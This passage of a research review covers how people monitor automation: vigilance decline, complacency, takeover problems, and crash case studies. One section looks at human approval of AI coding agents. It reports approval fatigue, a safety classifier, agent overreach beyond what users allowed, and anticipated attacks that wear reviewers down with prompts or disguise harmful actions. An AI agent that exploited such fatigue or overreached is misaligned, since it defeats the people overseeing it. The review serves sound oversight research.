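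Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested the idea that people become mindless. They had 64 students act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes, viewing 20 images of parts a minute. Each part was a large dot between two small ones, and one part in 20 was damaged, with a small dot too far from the centre. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part, while the others pressed it only for good parts. Earlier researchers had designed this second version to encourage mindless, routine responding. If it did, students should have found it less effortful and less stressful than the first.

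Detections declined in both versions, but less among the students who pressed for good parts. The two groups rated their mental workload almost identically, towards the upper end of a scale from 0 to 100. After the watch, both groups were more distressed and less engaged than the questionnaire's norm. Their worry about how well they were doing rose from 0.20 standard deviations below the norm to 0.56 above it.

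Grier and colleagues established that monitoring can be tiring and unpleasant even when very little happens, so an operator with little to do may still find the work hard. Their results are weaker evidence that attention runs out, because struggling against boredom can also make a task feel effortful. A separate group rated their workload much lower after sorting playing cards, but they had sorted for only four minutes, so the comparison shows little about what makes a 50-minute task tiring.

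If monitoring depletes attention, harder tasks should produce a steeper decline. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* describes an experiment in which people had to withhold a response to rare targets. Their accuracy fell from 59 to 50 per cent over four blocks of trials when the task was demanding, but stayed at around 65 per cent when it was easy. However, Hemmerich and colleagues review experiments in which people did worse on less demanding tasks, and others in which making a task more varied or engaging helped. In one, performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though a later experiment did not replicate this.

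Mind-wandering increases as performance gets worse. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) gave 310 students a ten-minute online task and interrupted them 15 times to ask where their attention had been. On a scale from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task), the average rose from about 1.4 in the first third to 1.8 in the last. Students whose mind-wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between the two changes was −0.48). Wandering thoughts may have caused the errors, or something else, such as tiredness, may have caused both.

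Students who said they were more motivated had smaller increases in mind-wandering and response-time variability, but their accuracy did not decline significantly less. If a sense of control protects attention by making operators care more about the task, they might therefore report fewer stray thoughts but still miss just as many signals. However, the students rated their motivation after the task, so their ratings may partly reflect how they thought it had gone.

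Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) tested the resource-control theory in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, using data from 617 people who had done a 33-minute task. On some trials, people reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows around it. The more those arrows slowed them down or misled them, the weaker their executive control. On other trials, they had to notice that the central arrow was out of line. Executive control and detection both declined over time, but the correlation between these declines was only −0.14. People whose executive control did not decline still detected fewer signals as the task went on. Declining executive control may contribute to the vigilance decrement, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

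Rewards also have some effect on performance. Luna and colleagues cite an experiment in which an unexpected payment after an hour partly restored it. In the abstract of *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016), Esterman, Grosso and colleagues report that in their earlier work, continuous rewards improved performance overall without slowing its decline. That fits the resource-depletion theory, since extra motivation would not restore attention that had run out. But Esterman and colleagues raise another possibility, that people lose motivation as the amount they can still win shrinks. The unexpected payment is harder for the depletion theory to explain, unless people hold some attention in reserve for when it seems worth using.

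Researchers have not settled on one theory of why attention declines during monitoring. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people detect targets while doing a driving-like tracking task. They concluded that overload, underload and the appeal of doing something else all contribute. Reducing an operator's workload may therefore help in one job but worsen monitoring in another that is already dull.

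### Choosing an easy or a hard task

The human-factors researcher Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement arises largely because experimenters make people monitor something they have not chosen to monitor. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers in automated cars also become worse at detecting critical events over time, so the problem is not confined to laboratories. But they also cite a study of people checking mammograms in which sensitivity did not fall. The stakes there are far higher than in an experiment, which may have kept them motivated.

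If imposing the task causes some of the decline, letting people choose it should help. Dember, Galinsky and Warm (1992), in *The role of choice in vigilance performance*, tested this with 80 students, who watched a white bar flash on a screen every 1.5 seconds for 50 minutes. One flash in 40 was shorter, and the students had to press the space bar when they saw it. The experimenters told half the students that the task had an easy and a hard version and asked which they wanted, while the other half got no choice.

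The choice was an illusion, because the experimenters assigned everyone at random. The short flashes lasted about half as long as the normal ones in the easy version and about four-fifths as long in the hard version. Of the 40 students who thought they were choosing, 28 asked for the easy version but only 20 got it, so at least eight did a version they had not picked.

Detections fell over time in both groups, but significantly less among the students who thought they had chosen (p < 0.027). Their detection rate over the whole session was not significantly higher. Each ten-minute period had only ten signals, so each student's score is a rough measure, but the result is direct evidence that believing one has a choice can affect vigilance.

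False alarms fell from 3.18 per cent in the first ten minutes to 1.45 per cent in the last, and choice did not significantly affect them. Dember and colleagues took this to mean that choice had helped people perceive the signals, not just made them readier to respond. The result fits equally well with students looking away less often when they had a choice. In the last ten minutes, the average student gave about six false alarms. Someone who looked away for a quarter of that time would miss a quarter of the signals they could otherwise have caught, but would give only one or two fewer false alarms, a difference that could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

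Szalma and Hancock (2006), in *Performance, Workload, And Stress In Vigilance*, offered people a similar choice, then gave some the version they wanted and others the version they had rejected. A comparison group had no choice. People who got their preferred version detected more signals, but did not find the task less demanding or stressful. People who got the version they had rejected performed worse than the comparison group. Both effects were stronger when events came slowly, as they do in many monitoring jobs.

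On the proposed chain, a loss of control both weakens attention and adds to strain. But in this study, getting their choice helped people detect signals without making them feel any better. They may have performed better because they tried harder, in which case there is no reason to expect the work to have felt easier. Dember and colleagues had not measured workload or stress, so their experiment cannot settle the matter.

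The benefit of choice was less clear in *The Effect Of Perceived Choice On Performance, Workload, And Stress* (Isard and Szalma, 2015), which used a task where people moved through a scene viewed in first person. A perceived choice of difficulty only marginally reduced false alarms and frustration.

### Choosing a break, and supportive instructions

Operators can seldom choose how hard their job is, but many could have some say over their breaks. In *'I need a break'*, Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues (2021) let one group choose how long to rest during a vigilance task. A second group had breaks matched to the lengths the first group chose, and a third had no break. Comparing the first two groups let the researchers separate the effect of choosing from the effect of resting.

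Performance and engagement with the task declined in all three groups, and distress rose, although people worried less. People who chose their break gave fewer false alarms than those with an imposed break, but they had also adopted a stricter criterion, meaning they needed stronger evidence before they responded. An operator who reacted the same way might make fewer wrong overrides without getting any better at finding the machine's mistakes. That could be useful where operators interfere too much, but a stricter criterion may be dangerous where a missed override can kill someone.

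Supervisors could also try giving instructions that support people's sense of choice. Neigel (2017), in *Beyond Compliance*, describes an earlier experiment by Deci and colleagues in which people did a boring dot-watching task. They were more likely to continue voluntarily when the experimenter had explained the task's purpose, admitted that it was boring and given them some control. Deci and colleagues did not record how well people did the task, so Neigel ran a pilot study with 43 students, using similar instructions and a 24-minute vigilance task. The instructions had no significant effect on performance, so making operators more willing to keep monitoring may not help them notice more signals. However, Neigel cautions that many students found the signals hard to see and caught very few, which would have made a benefit difficult to detect.

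### A choice of conditions and a part in the decision

Dember and colleagues' experiment comes close to the test that Chen and Zhang's balloon game could not provide, because it changed whether people thought they had a choice while keeping the task the same. But the students did not rate how much control they felt, and Dember and colleagues attribute the result to commitment, since people may persist longer with a task they think they chose. Commitment to a task is different from a sense of agency. A student who had asked for the hard version had no more influence over the next flash than one who had not been asked.

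Letting operators choose the conditions of a task also doesn't give them most of what they need to take part in a decision. Suppose a hospital lets radiologists choose when they review scans that software has already marked. They might concentrate for longer and notice more of the obvious mistakes, but they wouldn't know more about how the software reached its answer, or have more time for each scan or more authority to reject the result. The vigilance experiments mostly required people to pay attention to a simple difference on a screen, whereas a radiologist can look straight at a wrong output and still not recognise it as wrong.

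Letting operators control the pace of their work brings them closer to participating, because it can give them time to check. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people do better on vigilance tasks when they control how quickly the items appear. An office that reviews automated decisions on benefit claims could let its staff work this way, but an air traffic controller cannot pause the aircraft. Periodically handing the task back to operators would involve them more, since they would then make the decisions.

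An employer who offers operators a choice should honour it. If Szalma and Hancock's result holds in workplaces, asking operators which shifts or displays they prefer and then assigning the alternative could leave them less attentive than if nobody had asked.

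## Why people stop checking reliable automation

When a machine has worked well for weeks and other work is waiting, an operator may stop checking the machine and turn to that work, even if they aren't tired or bored. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency when the operator checks less often than the machine's real risk of failure warrants.

Complacency differs from the vigilance decrement, which occurs even when monitoring is a person's only task. It is also an alternative explanation for the inattention in the proposed causal chain, because operators who trust a machine may neglect it without feeling a loss of control.

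### Steady and changing reliability

The standard experiment is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people flew a simulated flight on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions and corrected most of them. They also had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed the same, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine switched.

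When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. Fatigue from watching the gauges should have hurt their performance here too, so it is more likely that people using automation of constant reliability had moved their attention to the tracking and fuel tasks.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier version of the experiment with 24 people. They monitored four gauges with 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. The computer caught 14 of these at high reliability and 9 at low reliability, leaving the other 2 or 7 to the person. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted. After the first 40 minutes, people whose computer changed in reliability were catching more than 80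 per cent of these failures, while the detection rate of those whose computer stayed constant remained low. The researchers switched off the automatic correction for the last 20 minutes. The people who had used the constant computer improved but still did not catch up.

Among people whose computer had constant reliability, the level of reliability made no significant difference. They checked a computer that missed 7 of 16 faults about as little as one that missed 2. The researchers had borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and then stop revising it. On this account, people stop checking more because the machine's performance never changes than because it is good. However, each group was small, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of reliability.

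These results cast doubt on the idea that operators neglect a machine because they have lost their part in the decision. Both groups had the same controls and the same job, and on average the computer left both the same number of faults to catch, so a difference in participation can't explain why one group did so much better. Nobody measured how much control the operators felt they had, so a difference in that might still explain it. In the dot-cloud experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues, intentional binding was strongest with the least reliable machine, and perhaps a computer that keeps changing also makes people feel more involved.

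The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the other two tasks because the gauges were now automated, but also to supervise the automation because it was imperfect. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions.

### A shared cause for complacency and automation bias

Automation bias means following an automated system's output, or taking the lack of an alert to mean nothing is wrong, instead of weighing the available evidence. It leads to errors of omission and commission. For example, when software marks suspicious areas on a scan, a radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it makes an error of omission, and one who orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it makes an error of commission.

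Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of studies and proposed that attention links them. In their model, an operator's attitudes, the other demands of the job, and the machine's past behaviour can all incline the operator to rely on the machine. The operator then looks less at the machine and at the raw information behind its output. While the machine is right, this has no bad consequences, which encourages the operator to look even less. When the machine does fail, the operator no longer has the information that would reveal the failure, and so does nothing about a silent failure or follows wrong advice.

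Competing tasks are essential to explaining complacency. An operator who has only one gauge to watch loses little by checking it. If the operator must also steer an aircraft and balance fuel, each check takes attention away from tasks that visibly need it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated task for the operator's attention.

Automation bias may depend on attention as well as being a bias in how people make decisions. A radiologist with only one scan to read and no other work might still defer to the software, believing it is more accurate. Removing competing work would therefore probably help radiologists who are too busy to check the software more than those who defer to it.

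Experts are also prone to complacency and automation bias. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. This is less surprising if both problems stem from attention. An experienced pilot reads an instrument better than a novice does, but only after looking at it. The experienced pilot has also usually seen the automation work properly many more times.

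### When a check is worth its cost

Some human-factors researchers dislike the word "complacency". Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that using it blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). A related objection is that an operator who checks a reliable machine less often may be making a sensible choice, because attention is limited and other tasks matter too.

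This objection can be made exact. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong output gets through, and *c* the cost of a check, including the work the operator could have done instead. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong output does 500 units of damage, and a check takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. The expected loss from leaving an output unchecked is 0.5 units, less than the effort of checking it. An operator who accepts every output will eventually let a bad one through, but will still have made the better choice. With these values, checking becomes worthwhile when more than 1 output in 500 is wrong.

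The operator doesn't know the true failure rate, however, and has to act on a belief about it.

| True failure rate | Operator's belief | True expected loss without a check | What the operator does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | Doesn't check | Reasonable |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | Doesn't check | Wrong belief, but no harm done |
| 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | Doesn't check | Complacent |
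| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 0.5 | Checks | Wastes effort |

When the true rate is 1 in 250, each skipped check saves the operator 1 unit but loses them 2 on average. Skipping is consistent with what they believe about the rate, but that belief is wrong.

Operators can easily form such a belief. If 1 output in 250 is wrong, an operator who has handled 100 outputs has a 67 per cent chance of having encountered no errors. Someone who has stopped checking may not notice later errors, so their confidence can keep growing despite them.

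An operator may also know the risk and accept it. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, recommends that investigators drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person misjudged the risk or tolerated it. In the terms used here, an operator who misjudges the risk has *p* wrong, and better information about the failure rate would help. It would not help an operator who tolerates the risk, having decided that *L* is bearable. Tolerance is a particular problem when the operator has to do the slow, tedious checks and somebody else suffers the loss.

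A missed failure doesn't by itself prove complacency. In the flight simulation, a fault stayed on the gauges for ten seconds, so someone who glanced at them every 20 seconds would miss about half the faults. If looking more often would have hurt their tracking and fuel management more than it helped them catch faults, missing half was the best they could do. A researcher has to work out how often they should have looked before calling them complacent.

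*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation of the same kind. The model compares ways of dividing attention and finds the most efficient one. This was the same however reliable the automation was, which could happen if looking at the gauges is so small a burden that it is worthwhile in every case. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas it should have become less efficient if growing trust had been making them complacent.

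The participants monitored the gauges poorly, but perhaps not for the reason usually assumed. They also don't seem to have gained much by neglecting them. In the 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant differences in performance on the manual tasks. This counts against the view that participants made a worthwhile trade by giving the gauges less attention, although the experiment could have missed a small gain.

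### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's automated driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored her previous positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent.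 Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take control. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements.

The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking there, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road that evening. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

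Investigators ruled out fatigue. The operator had started her shift about two and a half hours earlier but had spent only about 45 minutes at the wheel, and the system had been driving for 19 of those minutes. She had finished a three-week training course, completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and recently received a reward for good performance. The NTSB concluded that her long distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency".

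One crash can't establish why the operator looked away. She may have trusted the car, found the job dull, or wanted to watch the show. It is easier to show that she was checking too little. Uber's test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. If a life is valued at, say, $10 million, one death in 50,000 trips comes to $200 a trip, far more than it costs to have someone watch the road for one trip. The true figure is probably higher, because other operators were presumably watching and preventing some accidents.

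She could not have judged the danger reliably from her own experience. Even if 1 trip in 100 required an emergency takeover, which would be an alarming rate, nearly half of operators would complete 73 trips without one.

The investigators cited research showing that people detect fewer failures when a system rarely fails. The 1992 flight simulation did not show this effect, but its better computer still missed 2 of every 16 faults, which makes it far less reliable than a car that completes thousands of trips without hitting anyone.

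Moray and Inagaki's complaint about poor design also partly applies here. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, who now had to both watch the road and enter notes on a tablet. Cameras in the cars filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's lack of adequate means of dealing with complacency as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

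### Approving what AI agents do

Many programmers now monitor coding agents, which are AI systems that write software, run commands and change files. An agent may ask for permission before each step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. The company thinks this suggests that they approve out of habit, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, nearly all of which a perfect reviewer would approve too. The approval rate alone can't show whether people are checking too little.

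A better test is to show people commands that are known to be dangerous. In one such test run by Anthropic, according to the vendor blog Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The later rate is barely higher than the rate at which ordinary Claude Code users refuse commands of any kind. An automatic classifier stopped 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands.

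Anthropic used its comparison to justify letting the classifier replace most of these prompts, so it had an interest in the result. A high detection rate is also less impressive if the classifier blocks many safe commands, though Anthropic says its automatic mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The decline in the human detection rate is harder to dismiss, because the classifier's rate stayed flat through the session, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

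It is unclear whether this decline is due to fatigue. By the fiftieth prompt, a person has been answering prompts for a long time and has seen dozens of harmless ones, so either tiredness or trust could explain it. A break would help to separate the two. If people caught more dangerous commands after a rest, they had probably been tired, because a rest should not reduce their trust in the agent.

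People approve fewer bad actions in some settings. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people in the ordinary human-in-the-loop condition each saw prompts for seven actions that went beyond what the agent ought to do. They approved 40 per cent of these actions, which is a lot but far less than in Anthropic's test. Seven bad actions in a short experiment may be too few to wear anyone down, or the actions may have been easier to spot.

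Another group wrote their own rules in advance for what the agent could do. This gave them more of a say but did not protect them. In the initial sample of 94 people, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group. They also approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts. They saw prompts only for the actions that their rules referred to them, so the 67 per cent is not evidence that writing rules made them careless.

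Approval prompts can be too frequent or too uninformative for users to review properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code is inside. Because the paper analyses only reports of problems, it can't show how often automatic approval does harm.

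People have less reason to check when the prompt is uninformative. In the example where 1 output in 250 is wrong, a check that always finds the error saves 2 units on average and takes 1. If the prompt shows so little that a careful reader would catch only four errors in ten, the check saves 0.8 units and is no longer worth making. Clicking "approve" without reading is then sensible, and telling people to be more careful would waste their time. The remedy is a prompt that shows what the command will do to their files.

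Users seem to adjust how much they check. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) supervised agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the task's importance, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. That may be right, although people can also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job differently. Either way, they use their authority to change what the agent does, which they rarely do with individual commands.

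With AI agents, the failure rate may no longer be a fixed number that a user could in principle learn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear users down with prompts, or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. An attacker who knows that people stop reading after 50 prompts can wait for the fifty-first, so the user could not infer from a long run of safe commands that the next one is safe.

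## Taking control back after a period of monitoring

When a machine fails, disengages or does something wrong, the operator monitoring it has to take over. Operators may do this slowly or poorly, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Reduced checking explains part of the problem, but even operators who were paying attention can struggle after they know that something is wrong.

### The steps of a takeover

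To take over, an operator has to notice the problem, rebuild a picture of what is happening, diagnose the cause, choose a response and carry it out. Each step leaves less time for the later ones. Suppose a fault becomes irreversible after 30 seconds, and an operator already in control would take 20 seconds to deal with it. An operator who has been monitoring, and who takes 8 seconds longer to notice the fault and 5 seconds longer to understand it, will need 33 seconds and be too late, even if they choose and act just as quickly.

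*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) points out that a monitor has little to do yet must watch many indicators. A pilot flying by hand may feel a fault in the way the aircraft responds, while a monitor has to find it on a display or wait for an alarm. One of the paper's examples is a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one person on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly and were relying on a warning system that failed.

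People may notice more when they keep part of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer located and identified targets for pilots. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they still controlled the release of the weapon than when the whole job was automated.

After noticing a fault, an operator needs situation awareness. In Endsley's standard account, this consists of perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. An air traffic controller who has been directing aircraft has already done all three, but one who has only been approving a computer's decisions may have seen the same data without having to work out what would happen next. Kaber and Endsley call this passive information processing. The operator still scans the displays and judges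 the machine's actions, but no longer plans or chooses between responses.

Operators have difficulty diagnosing a problem if they don't know what the machine was doing. Suppose an autopilot has been holding the rudder over to make up for a weak engine. When the pilot disconnects the autopilot, the aircraft swings to one side, and the pilot has to work out whether the engine, the autopilot or their own handling caused the swing.

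Operators must also decide what to neglect, because their other work doesn't stop during a takeover. Stasch and Mack, in *When automation fails* (2025), had 48 people do a tracking task alongside three others. In one condition, the automatic tracking failed half the time. People told to put tracking first tracked more accurately in the first two seconds after taking over than people told to treat all the tasks equally. The gain was tiny, since both average errors round to 0.07. When told to put tracking first, people also caught fewer signals on the gauges over the whole experiment, an average of 4.7 instead of 5.4.

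Carrying out the response takes skill, and starting late makes it harder because the process has moved further from normal. Bainbridge's former experts, who overshot when they took over a plant, had difficulty carrying out the response and also poorly understood what the plant was doing.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls at once. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

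According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the pilots noticed within seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. They could have kept the aircraft level by holding a suitable nose angle and engine power. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet. It lost speed until it stalled, when the wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either.

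The original fault lasted only about a minute. But once the measured speed fell very low, the computer treated its readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings, and never identified the stall.

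The crew had full control of the aircraft but did not understand what it was doing. It is less clear how much their earlier monitoring was to blame. They were still attending to the flight about two minutes before the autopilot disconnected, when they changed course slightly because of the weather. The co-pilots had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. The surprise and the misleading warning could also have confused a crew who had been flying by hand, but that crew would probably have known which nose angle and power setting had just been keeping the aircraft level.

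### Watching compared with deciding

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested whether monitoring itself makes people worse at taking over. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. At the lowest level of automation, they decided alone. At successively higher levels, the system advised them, made the decision but needed their consent, acted unless they vetoed it, or acted without them. The system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

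People took longer to decide after the failure if they had been using full automation than if they had been deciding by hand. Those with low situation awareness also tended to decide more slowly, and people lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions.

People using the automation knew the basic facts as well as those working by hand, but were worse at understanding what the facts meant. Tiredness or distraction should have made them miss facts too, so Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People watching a machine decide don't have to work out what the information means for the decision, as they would if they were making it themselves.

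This explanation doesn't require operators to feel less in control. An operator could feel fully in charge of a reliable assistant and still not have thought about the problem enough to take over.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared ten levels of automation. Thirty students had to eliminate boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. In some sessions, the computer handed control back three times without warning, for a minute each time. In others, the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students what was going on.

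The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans themselves and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped devise the plans, perhaps because considering its suggestions took time. But the level of automation had no clear relation to how well they performed after control returned to them, and their situation awareness tended to be better at higher levels. The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results on how automation affects awareness.

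### Tall trees and hard falls

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), summarise a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less workload while the machine worked, but they also had less situation awareness, and they performed worse when the machine failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

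Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and from worst to best performance, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

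| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show the direction of an effect and how consistent it was, but not its size. A takeover that is half a second slower counts as much as one that is a minute slower if both differences are significant. Of the nine experiments that tested performance after a failure, five found that more automation made it worse, and the other four found little or no effect, or a slight improvement.

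Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Among experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers suggest that people stay more aware when they choose actions themselves. But only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. The researchers also identified the boundary from results they already had. The boundary is plausible and fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, but it needs more evidence.

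In the ONERA flight experiment, people also felt less in control once the machine chose the heading. This doesn't show that feeling less in control causes the poor takeovers, because the people who rated their control were not the ones who had to take over. Taking a decision away from someone could easily cause both effects separately.

In the experiments pooled in the meta-analysis, each increase in automation seemed to improve routine performance and increase the risk after a failure, with no threshold below which performance improved without added risk. The meta-analysis therefore does not support a simple rule that a medium level of automation is best, although Kaber and Endsley had recommended intermediate levels to keep people involved. A designer has to consider how often the machine will fail and how much harm a poor takeover would do.

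### Professional crews in a realistic control room

Jamieson and Skraaning object that these results come mostly from students doing unfamiliar tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone else, and they show no consistent pattern. In routine conditions, more automation improved the performance of airline pilots, worsened that of military personnel doing a task outside their expertise, and had no effect in the other two experiments. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect of automation there either.

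In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report an experiment with licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. A computerised system with four settings, from manual operation to a high degree of automation, helped the crews carry out operating procedures.

The crews began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open. The crews then had to deal with another disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical failure, and finally with an automatic reactor shutdown. The stuck valve caused trouble again during both events. The best response was to block the line by closing a second valve, but not every crew worked this out.

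The lumberjack model predicted that crews using more automation would have a lower workload, poorer awareness and more difficulty with the failure. Instead, their measured awareness improved with more automation, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in the scores. Automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the model to complex work.

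Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve that failed was part of the plant, while the procedure system worked as designed. A proper test would have the procedure system recommend a wrong step or fail to report a problem. It is unsurprising if crews handle a plant fault as well or better with help from a working system. The procedure system did stop when the valve stuck, because its next step required the valve to be closed, so the crews lost its help. But a problem is easier to notice when the system stops than when it continues and gives wrong advice.

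The measure of awareness is also open to question. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with experts' judgments. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. But the stuck valve came up throughout the scenario, so operators who failed to see its importance had probably misunderstood the situation.

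Wickens and colleagues also suspect that the experiment was too small, with eight crews in each condition. If eight crews each work under two settings and their results are compared, an ordinary statistical test will detect a difference of one standard deviation only about two times in three. Jamieson and Skraaning later ran an analysis with two more scenarios and much more statistical power, and still found no significant effect on response time or performance. Small numbers are unlikely to explain the whole result, though a modest effect could have gone undetected.

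The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, a finding that Wickens and colleagues think deserves more weight. These reports may simply reflect unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation. But if they are accurate, the crews felt less involved and still handled the failure about as well, which counts against the idea that losing the feeling of control leads directly to worse performance.

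Expertise could explain the difference from the student experiments. Failures in laboratory studies usually come at random, so participants cannot learn when to expect them. Professional operators often know which conditions the automation handles badly and can prepare for them. Realistic settings also give operators written procedures, alarms and colleagues who may spot what they have missed. Studies with professional crews usually change all of these together, so it is hard to tell which one protects performance. The type of failure is a simpler explanation, and researchers could test it by giving licensed crews a procedure system that sometimes recommends the wrong step.

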